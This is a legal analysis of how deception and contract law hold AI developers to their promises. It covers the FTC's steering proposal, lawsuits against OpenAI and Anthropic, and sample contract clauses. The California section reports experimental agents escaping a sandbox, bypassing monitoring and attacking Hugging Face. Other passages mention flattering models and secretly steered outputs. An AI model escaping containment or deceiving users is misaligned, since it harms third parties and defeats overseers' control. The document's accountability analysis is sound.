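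A public log of defaults would be the easiest of the four to implement. Each entry would give the setting, its old and new values, the date, and the plans and versions affected. With it, Pro and Max subscribers could have seen in mid-April that they were still on medium effort. The log would need to include system prompt instructions and gradual rollouts, during which two customers can have different defaults on the same day. Some entries might reveal experiments to competitors or help attackers learn which actions an agent takes without asking. The concern is modest for permissions, since Anthropic already publishes a long list of what its classifier blocks and allows.

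## Laws against deceptive business practices

US regulators can sue a developer over what it tells the public, even if no one has a contract with the developer. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. These laws would have applied if Anthropic had moved Claude Code users to auto mode while still advertising that the agent asked before every command. Anthropic avoided this problem by announcing the switch.

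### The FTC's three-part test

The FTC's test for deception dates from a policy statement of 1983. The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, a nonprofit research center, sets out its three elements in comments to the agency:

1. A company makes a representation or omission, or engages in a practice, that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The FTC judges this from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as parents, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
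3. The matter is material, which means it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product.

As the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, the FTC has to show only that a claim was likely to mislead. It doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived or prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also often presumes that an express claim is material, since companies rarely advertise things that buyers don't care about.

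The test could apply to a promise in a model spec, such as OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. If OpenAI secretly instructed ChatGPT to recommend a business partner's laptops, that promise, which is an express representation, would be false. Because the promise says "intentionally," the FTC would have to prove intent, which it normally doesn't have to do. The hidden instruction would matter to somebody asking which laptop to buy.

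OpenAI's best defense would be that hardly any ChatGPT users read the Model Spec. The FTC could answer that those who do would take "never" literally. It could also argue that OpenAI deceived users by omission, because someone who has never heard of the spec would still want to know that a recommendation was rigged. The case looks strong in theory if the FTC obtained the system message, and it can demand such records before it sues.

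The rule against flattery would be much harder to enforce. If a new model flattered users as GPT-4o did, OpenAI could point to the spec's disclaimer, which would lead a reasonable reader to expect some failures.

### Puffery, aims and outdated statements

Some claims, which lawyers call puffery, are too vague to be legally misleading. ICLE suggests that a court might treat Grok's description of itself as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" as puffery. A developer's statement that safety is central to its mission is probably puffery too. But a statement that it monitors every test of its agents is not, because an investigator could find an unmonitored test.

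A company that states an aspiration makes a factual claim about its present intentions. OpenAI's statement that its public spec matches the behavior it intends would be false if the company secretly had a contrary goal, but not if it honestly tried to train that behavior and failed. Internal records, such as instructions to the people who grade a model's answers during training, would show which had happened.

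A statement can also become misleading because the product changes. Suppose a developer's help page correctly says in May that its agent asks before deleting files. In August the developer changes the default and forgets to update the page, so anyone who reads it after that is misinformed. Correcting the page protects new customers, but it doesn't help those who read it in May and have no reason to look again. To act on their behalf, the FTC would have to argue that the developer's failure to tell them about the change was a deceptive omission. The agency has made similar arguments in privacy cases when companies changed how they used data they had already collected.

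### Are voluntary pledges enforceable?

When seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, some lawyers argued that the pledges had more force than the word "voluntary" suggested. A company doesn't have to promise outside testing, but if it tells the public that it does such testing and then doesn't, it may be engaging in deception. The FTC had already used this reasoning for more than two decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

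The argument is sound, but the wording of the commitments limits it. The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations cover the same issues, so a company that later changed its mind could say its original statement was true. Materiality is another difficulty, because a pledge to protect model weights from theft might matter to a hospital choosing a supplier but probably doesn't matter to a student paying for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, but missing evidence doesn't prove a breach. The FTC could use its subpoena powers to find out more, but it does not appear to have tested the argument in a case about the commitments.

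The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. For example, the agency alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. Instead it obtains an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and a company that violates the order faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation. The first case may therefore cost a large developer very little, but the order can legally bind the developer to a promise it was previously free to drop.

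### The 2026 proposal on steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI models that developers have deliberately steered away from accurate answers. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the existing ban on deception to companies that market AI systems, without creating a new offense. The law firm BCLP calls policy statements the least binding form of guidance an agency can give and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one.

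The theory starts from what customers expect. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that developers have presented their models, openly or by implication, as designed to give accurate, objective and useful answers within technical limits. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that the FTC quotes the companies' marketing to support this. Customers also expect accuracy because they use these tools to solve problems and find information. A developer may therefore deceive them if it deliberately designs its model to pursue some other goal without disclosing it. The goal might be ideological, or the developer might be responding to political pressure or trying to avoid liability under a state law.

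The FTC says that hallucinations, the false statements models produce because of technical limitations, generally don't raise the same concern. Developers can also avoid liability by disclosing that they are putting other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect. The proposal, as reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires them to make this clear, so a disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

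Laws against deceptive business practices give developers a reason to publish a spec, since a clear account of a model's aims would make it harder to accuse them of hiding those aims. However, a long document that few customers open might not be prominent enough to count as disclosure.

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, but the proposal took more than six months. In announcing it, the FTC singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. Under the act, which Colorado had revised in May 2026, developers can be liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use AI.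 The FTC fears that some developers would quietly alter their models' answers to reduce that risk. It argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deceiving customers, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

### Objections to the proposal

ICLE argues that developers' statements may not support a deception case. OpenAI has said that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms not to rely on outputs without checking them independently, and Google, DeepSeek and xAI give similar warnings. None of the policies ICLE examined promises perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. ICLE concludes that detailed warnings would probably outweigh broad marketing claims, and that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

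That argument is persuasive for ordinary errors, but less so for deliberate steering. A warning that Grok may be wrong would not have disclosed the February 2025 instruction that favored Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The FTC would still have had to show that xAI was responsible, since the company blamed a rogue employee. OpenAI's promise about objectivity would give the agency a much more specific claim to enforce than the general marketing ICLE discusses.

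ICLE also objects on free-speech grounds. It regards a chatbot's answers as protected expression, and thinks an agency that decided which answers were accurate enough would become an arbiter of truth. Advertising gets weaker protection, so the FTC can still pursue false claims about a product. When enforcing a spec, the FTC could therefore check whether a developer secretly added an instruction, or skipped a test it claimed to run, without deciding whether any of the model's political answers were correct.

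Others dispute what the FTC means by accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), says the proposal misunderstands how developers build AI systems. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects the idea that removing bias deceives consumers. If a hiring model was trained on the decisions of managers who underrated women, correcting that bias would make it worse at predicting what those managers would have decided, but might make it better at predicting who would do the job well. A developer would need to know which of these the FTC considers accurate.

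The argument about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and Section 5, and courts are generally reluctant to find that federal law implicitly displaces state consumer protection. The FTC's disclosure rule makes a conflict harder to show, because a developer could satisfy both Colorado's law and Section 5 by adjusting its model to avoid discriminatory results in Colorado and telling its customers so. A conflict would arise only if a state also forbade the disclosure.

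Some critics, such as Bilal Sayyed of the think tank TechFreedom, accept part of the theory. His *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) says that people who use AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from those users would reasonably expect. He thinks other parts of the theory depart significantly from the FTC's usual analysis. The proposal also carries a risk for the FTC itself. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it to the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers.

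The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. The FTC can bring deception cases without one, because Section 5 already applies to AI companies. A final statement would mainly show developers which cases to expect.

### The FTC's subpoenas

On September 30, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

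Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. This combination of documents fits a deception inquiry, because the marketing would show what the companies told customers and the incident records could show whether it was true.

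The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its stock market listing to investors, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands are a way to gather evidence and do not establish that either company broke the law. The agency can make them without first filing a lawsuit, and they give it access to material that no user could obtain by testing a model.

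### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its safety assurances. That July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

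The state relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so the state could lose its deception claim and still win an order to make the testing safer.

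According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight. It also claimed to have robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

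California also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Breaking an internal rule usually doesn't deceive customers, because they never saw the rule. But if OpenAI told the public it had strict controls while its staff were bypassing them, the breach would be evidence that the public statements were false.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If OpenAI gave the impression that there were only 27, the omission of more than 50 others would be a strong basis for a deception claim. If it presented the 27 as examples, or counted incidents differently, the gap would be weaker evidence of deception. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide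 details of all the incidents.

The state can seek $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation, and courts have some freedom in choosing how to count. If the court counted 80 incidents, the maximum for both defendants combined would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million times that a misleading statement reached a Californian, the maximum would be $5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, based on the number of misleading communications. California also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

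OpenAI described the attack in a report on August 26, before the suit. It acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected its customers' data, product functionality or service availability. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to its own customers. OpenAI's formal answer to the complaint was not yet due in early December, because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit.

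The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, California's AI safety law, so the state is not suing directly under that law. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

### Florida's case

Florida had sued OpenAI more than five months earlier, over harm to ChatGPT users.

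| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 16, 2026 | June 1, 2026 |
| Named defendants | Two OpenAI entities | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally |
| Main subject | Testing and monitoring of experimental agents | ChatGPT's safety, reliability and effects on users |
| Main claims | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, public nuisance |
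| Penalty | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | Up to $10,000 per willful violation |

Under the test in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which closely resembles the FTC's, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, capable of complex tasks and adequately tested, and failed to warn of its dangers. It also alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely suggests that it has human characteristics.

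Some of these claims are easier to prove than others. Florida cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which the company will probably call puffery. The claim about testing is firmer because a court could compare OpenAI's safety framework with a record of what the company did. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation, and so neglected extensive checks that the framework required.

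Florida's case may also test how far disclaimers protect a developer. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements presented ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI's terms of use do contain that warning. But ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive statement, and few people read the terms before acting on an advertisement.

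Florida's complaint mentions the Model Spec only to explain why a Florida court has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent. It describes the spec as setting "policies and requirements" for ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI describes most of it as a target. The deception claim does not accuse OpenAI of breaking any rule in the spec. Florida has a wider range of statements to challenge than California does, but they are vaguer, and its complaint combines them with allegations of deaths, addiction and declining cognitive skills. Florida doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that an advertisement was misleading, but it would have to prove causation for its negligence claims.

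### The incentive to promise less

Deception law supplies two of the conditions that most voluntary promises lack, somebody with standing to enforce them and a way to find breaches that outsiders can't see. California, for example, obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents from OpenAI itself. But public enforcers choose their cases, so a user with a good complaint cannot make the FTC act. The agency's priorities also change with its leadership. The commission, designed to have five members, voted 2–0 to publish the steering proposal.

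A more basic weakness is that deception law mostly punishes the mismatch between words and conduct. A developer can remove the mismatch by changing either one. Suppose a promise brings in business worth b, costs c to keep, and exposes the developer to an expected loss of p × q × L if it breaks the promise, with the symbols meaning what they did in the earlier formula. It has three choices:

- Make the promise and keep it, for a gain of b − c.
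- Make the promise and break it, for an expected gain of b − p × q × L.
- Promise nothing, for a gain of zero.

Suppose a promise would attract $600,000 of business and cost a developer $1 million to keep. If the expected loss from enforcement is $200,000, the developer does best by making the promise and breaking it, for a gain of $400,000. If stronger enforcement raises the expected loss to $2 million, the developer would lose $1.4 million by breaking the promise and $400,000 by keeping it, so it makes no promise. This stops customers from being misled without making them any safer. Even under stronger enforcement, the developer would make the promise and keep it only if it attracted more than $1 million of business.

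This is a particular problem for safety because the business a promise attracts depends on what customers will pay for, while careful testing also protects people who aren't customers. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had never bought anything from OpenAI. A developer might therefore find that a promise to monitor its tests isn't worth making, even if monitoring would do far more good than it costs.

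Developers have already made some promises easier to escape. xAI, for example, changed "would" to "may" throughout much of its safety framework. The later wording would be easier to defend against a claim like California's, but this doesn't show that deception law prompted the change, since a developer might soften its wording for many other reasons.

Developers that avoid making promises still face some risk. The FTC's theory would also cover expectations that developers create without an express promise. Laws against unfair practices and public nuisance can apply to conduct that a company never mentioned, though the government has to prove harm or interference with public rights, which can be harder than proving that a statement was false. Withdrawing a promise can also attract attention, as it did when the Midas Project noticed that White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's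 website. Developers also still need to persuade hospitals, banks and governments that their models are safe to use, and those customers can insist on specific commitments and put them in a contract.

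## Contract law and the right to change the terms

Everyone who signs up for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini enters into a contract that the developer writes and keeps a broad right to change. Lawyers call the clause that reserves this right a unilateral modification clause. American courts limit these clauses, but the limits work better against changes to the contract's text than against changes to the product.

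### What consumers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on October 8, 2025. The table compares them with Google's general terms of May 2024, which cover Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the service | Allowed "from time to time"; notice and a refund if a service ends | Allowed at any time without notice | Reasonable notice of material changes that hurt users, except in emergencies |
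| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if material and adverse; otherwise effective on posting | Effective once posted or notified, if the user continues | Reasonable notice of material changes, with exceptions |
| Quality | "As is" | "As is" | Reasonable skill and care; otherwise "as is" |
| Most a user can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
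| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |

OpenAI's 30 days' notice applies to changes to its terms, so the company could replace the model behind ChatGPT without giving that notice. Anthropic reserves the right to decrease capacity limits and disclaims liability for any change to the service, though it promises not to raise a subscriber's price during a term already paid for. Google's promise of notice also covers the service itself, so a Gemini user who could prove that Google had made the product materially worse without notice would have the best argument for a breach.

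The row on disputes may matter most. Arbitration is a private hearing before someone other than a judge. OpenAI's users also give up the right to join a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many. The US Supreme Court upheld such waivers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), where a couple objected to a $30.22 tax on a phone advertised as free, an amount hardly anyone will arbitrate over. OpenAI lets users opt out within 30 days of creating an account, but new users have little reason to think about lawsuits.

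### Is a model spec part of the contract?

A court would probably hold that the Model Spec isn't part of OpenAI's contract with its users. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, a contract can include another document by reference, but the reference must be clear and the other side must be able to find the document easily. OpenAI's terms incorporate its Service Terms but don't mention the Model Spec. They also contain an entire-agreement clause, which is meant to stop either side from relying on promises made elsewhere. OpenAI leaves even its privacy policy out of the contract, so a judge is unlikely to read the spec into it.

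Users must comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available to them, but OpenAI accepts no matching duty to follow its own.

NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), filed in support of users who sued over scam advertisements on Facebook, argues that Facebook's terms and its published Community Standards show that Meta intended to be bound by them. If the appeals court agrees, users of AI models could make a similar argument about a spec. That argument would be harder to make, because OpenAI describes most of its spec as a target.

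Scattered statements are an even weaker basis for a contract. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, relying partly on emails with its founders. In an early ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, the judge held that the emails did not form an express contract, but she let him proceed with a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied one.

A description inside the product may carry more weight. In January 2026 a federal judge let users pursue contract claims over an Apple setting that allegedly failed to stop their data from being shared, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Dismissal Order Trims Claims In Class Case Over Apple's Shared Analytics Setting*, 2026). An agent's permission menu resembles that setting more than a spec does. If a user selects "ask before deleting" and the agent doesn't ask, the user can point to a specific option that the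 developer offered and didn't honor.

### Limits on changing the terms

The first limit is notice. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. Talk America later acquired that business and posted a revised contract on its website, adding charges, an arbitration clause and a class action waiver. Douglas kept using the service for four years and said nobody had told him about the changes. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a revised contract is only an offer until the customer accepts it, and that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have trouble enforcing a harmful new term against a user who had no notice of it, even if their terms say that changes take effect when posted.

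A promise is illusory if the party making it can escape it whenever it likes. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued the video rental chain for sharing her rental choices through Facebook. Blockbuster demanded arbitration, but a Texas federal court refused to order it because Blockbuster could change its terms at any time, with or without notice, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to disputes that had already arisen.

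That doctrine helped Harris because she wanted to escape a clause. It would do little for someone who wants a developer to keep a promise, since a court will not enforce a promise it finds illusory. California courts often avoid the problem by holding that a company must use its power to change a contract in good faith.

*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) shows how good faith can limit that power. The bank's agreements let it change any term of a customer's account, and in 1992 it announced in an insert mailed with account statements that disputes would go to arbitration. The original agreements didn't cover dispute resolution. A California appeals court held that the bank could change only the kinds of terms that customers could have anticipated when they signed up. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably adjust its usage limits, but it couldn't use its change clause to claim a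 share of what users earn from a chatbot's answers.

Customers have also won money under the notice rule. Safeway, a grocery chain, promised online shoppers the same prices as in its stores, then began adding a markup in April 2010 and disclosed it in its online terms in November 2011. Although the earlier terms had told customers to check for changes whenever they shopped, a federal court held in *Rodman v. Safeway* that the new wording did not bind people who had registered before the change and had no notice of it. Safeway had to pay about $31 million in damages, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2017.

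Rodman won on a promise in Safeway's standard terms, and the court could measure his loss from the markup. A user whose chatbot has become more flattering would find it much harder to put a dollar value on the loss. Either claim requires the old version of the contract. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its terms online, including those from May 2025, so its users can at least find out what they agreed to.

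### Changing the service under the same terms

If a developer's existing terms already allow it to give users a different model, it doesn't need new ones. Users would then have to argue that the developer exercised that right in bad faith, which is difficult when the contract expressly permits what it did. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right to market Tom Waits's recordings or not to market them. A California court held that good faith did not limit this choice, because the company had given enough in return elsewhere in the deal to make the contract binding.

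More recent rulings have gone both ways. Apple's agreement with app developers lets it stop offering an app at any time, with or without cause. When Apple removed the music app Musi, the app's maker sued for breach of contract and bad faith. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

Meta has done less well in court. In July 2026 another judge refused to dismiss a good-faith claim over Meta's removal of major apps from Portal display devices that customers had already bought (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Dismiss Claims Against Meta For Making ‘Portal’ Products Obsolete*, 2026). Meta must also face a contract claim by advertisers who accuse it of secretly changing its auction so that they paid more than promised. Eslinger reports in *Meta Must Face Contract Claim In Facebook Ad Pricing Suit* (2026) that the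 judge found Meta's agreements ambiguous.

An AI subscriber's position is closer to Musi's if the terms plainly allow the change, but closer to the advertisers' if the developer also made a specific promise that its general right to change the service doesn't clearly cancel. Buying a device outright may strengthen a good-faith claim, but a monthly subscriber owns nothing comparable.

### Warranties and reliance on a promise

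A published statement might count as an express warranty even if it isn't in the contract's text. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty". Selling something "as is" removes the implied warranties that the law would otherwise add, but it generally doesn't cancel an express warranty.

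Suppose OpenAI's sales staff send a school the promise about system messages and objectivity, the school buys ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI then secretly instructs the model to favor a political party. The school could argue that the promise was part of what it paid for. OpenAI would reply that ChatGPT is a service rather than goods, a question courts haven't settled for online software, and that the entire-agreement clause excludes the earlier promise from the contract. An ordinary subscriber who found the spec a year after signing up would have a weaker claim.

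Promissory estoppel doesn't require a contract. It applies when someone makes a clear promise, another person reasonably and foreseeably relies on it, and the reliance leaves that person worse off. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that an ex-boyfriend had posted with nude pictures of her. A Yahoo executive promised to personally take the matter to the staff responsible. The profiles stayed up for about two months, and a federal appeals court allowed Barnes to sue over the broken promise. But the judges added that a general monitoring policy would not be enough to create liability.

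A spec looks more like a general policy than the executive's promise to Barnes. Sam Altman's assurance of plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o was more specific, since he was answering users who had just lost the model. If he had promised 90 days' notice, a business that postponed moving to another model because of that promise might have had a claim.

### Kahn v. Anthropic

Karl Kahn sued Anthropic in June 2026 over how much use its most expensive individual plans provided. He had subscribed to Pro, upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026 and moved to Max 20x in April. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case, and the two want to represent all Max subscribers.

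Anthropic advertised the Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) calculates the difference from emails Anthropic sent when it announced the weekly limits in July 2025. Subscribers to each plan received only the figures for that plan, so nobody could compare the plans from one email.

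| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly hours of Claude Sonnet 4 | Multiple of Pro | Monthly price per weekly hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | 1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | $0.36–$0.71 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | $0.42–$0.83 |

Anthropic also advertised the 20x plan as a 50% saving, but measured by the week, an hour on that plan cost more than an hour on the cheaper plans. Kahn says that using all of a five-hour session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance, leaving room for fewer than seven such sessions a week.

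Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025, three months before it announced weekly limits. The advertised multiple applied to each session, so it was less likely to mislead buyers before a weekly limit existed. The later limit changed what the advertisement meant to a buyer, even though the multiple stayed the same.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its plans clearly referred to usage per session and that the plaintiffs had made "impermissible leaps", Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company denied ever promising fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

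In his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion in part and denied it in part. He found the advertising plausibly misleading because people who pay by the month could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to the month. Anthropic mentioned usage limits on its sales pages, but the explanation that the multiples applied per session was two links away.

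The contract and negligent misrepresentation claims survived, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Tse also let Smith proceed under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, rejecting Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under that law. He dismissed Kahn's claim under the same act because Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people who pay $200 a month for a coding agent will have the same difficulty, but a contract claim doesn't require them to show personal use.

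Tse dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. He also rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The plaintiffs had also pleaded bad faith, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) does not list that claim among those that survived. The plaintiffs had until December 2 to amend the dismissed claims. If they did not, Anthropic had until December 16 to respond to the existing complaint.

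In this early ruling, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so Anthropic may still win. But the split is useful to anyone drafting or challenging a developer's promise, because the plaintiffs did better with a claim about a number Anthropic advertised when it sold the plan than with a claim that it later reduced what subscribers got.

Around the time of the ruling, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with Ultra, which also costs $200 but promises ten times Pro's weekly capacity. The $100 plan now offers five times Pro's usage both per session and per week. Ultra's multiplier is half the old one, but Anthropic specifies the period it covers, so subscribers can check whether they receive what was promised.

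### Paying full price for a worse service

Isabelo Pascual's suit against Anthropic concerns the weeks in spring 2026 when Claude Code performed badly, partly because of changes Anthropic later explained in its postmortem. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Pascual also objects to a March 26 change that made subscribers use up their five-hour limits faster during weekday peak hours. Anthropic reset limits, then raised them and dropped the peak-hour rule on May 6. Pascual says nobody got a refund for the weeks before that, and he wants to represent people who subscribed directly between March 4 and May 6.

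Fortune quoted Anthropic in April as saying that the problems "had specific technical causes" and that it had shipped the fixes. That statement is a better defense against a charge of secrecy than against a demand for a refund. Anthropic has a stronger defense in its terms, which permit lower capacity limits and make no promise about quality. Pascual can reply that a right to change a service doesn't include a right to charge full price when it malfunctions. Anthropic described two of the three changes as mistakes, which would help him show that something went wrong but would be less help in showing that the company broke a promise.

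People bring these cases as class actions because each subscriber's claim is small. Two months of Pro cost about $40, so if a court decided that the faults had removed a quarter of the value, a subscriber would get $10, or $100 on Max 20x. Anthropic's liability cap wouldn't prevent either payment, since six months of fees come to $120 on Pro and $1,200 on Max 20x. Its terms rule out compensation for indirect losses, so the programmer who lost a day's work to the lower default effort probably couldn't recover the value of that day. Under OpenAI's terms, each subscriber who had not opted out would have to bring such a claim separately.

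Subscribers have sued Perplexity, which sells an AI search tool, as well as Anthropic over reduced service. Two users accuse Perplexity of "dramatically" cutting what subscribers could use partway through fixed terms without telling them, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*.

### What large customers can negotiate

Small businesses are in much the same position as consumers. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a standard form covering its API and workplace products, bind a customer that signs up. A bank or hospital with a large enough budget can instead ask for a separate agreement that fixes the model version and guarantees notice of changes, time to test a replacement, and the right to leave with a refund if the replacement fails.

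A customer whose contract fixes the model version has a right to that version and doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI has given API customers twice as much notice for some shutdowns as for others, so a customer that needs six months' notice should have that period written into the contract.

Governments have more leverage and more experience with such clauses. A contract clause that the US General Services Administration adopted in 2018 lets a supplier revise its standard terms unilaterally only if the change is not material. A change that reduces the overall level of service counts as material. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to seek contracts that require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features to a service.

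A negotiated promise can fail if another document overrides it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated that November, contain a clause giving them precedence over a customer's main agreement whenever the two conflict. A customer that negotiated 60 days' notice could lose it through a later edit to the online terms, unless its agreement settles which document takes precedence.

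### Sample wording for a behavioral commitment

Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that a coding agent will keep asking before it deletes files. Its contract might include the following:

| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Supplier shall run the Agent on the model snapshot, system prompt and settings listed in Schedule A." | Identifies what the promise covers, which a product name can't do. |
| "The Agent shall obtain an authorized user's approval before deleting any file outside its working folder." | Describes an act that both sides can observe, with no "aims to" or "where appropriate". |
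| "Supplier meets this commitment if the Agent deletes without approval in no more than 5 of 1,000 trials under Schedule B." | Settles in advance how many failures amount to a breach. |
| "Supplier shall give 60 days' written notice before changing anything in Schedule A. It may make an urgent security fix at once and shall report it within 24 hours." | Gives the hospital time to prepare without delaying emergency repairs. |
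| "Customer may test the new configuration during the notice period. If it fails, Supplier shall keep the old one available for 180 days." | Makes the change depend on the test and gives the hospital time to find another supplier. |
| "For each week of breach, Supplier shall credit 10% of the monthly fee. After four weeks Customer may terminate and recover prepaid fees." | Avoids having to prove what each failure cost. |
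| "This section prevails over any online terms. Only a document signed by both parties may change it." | Stops the supplier from removing the promise by editing a web page. |

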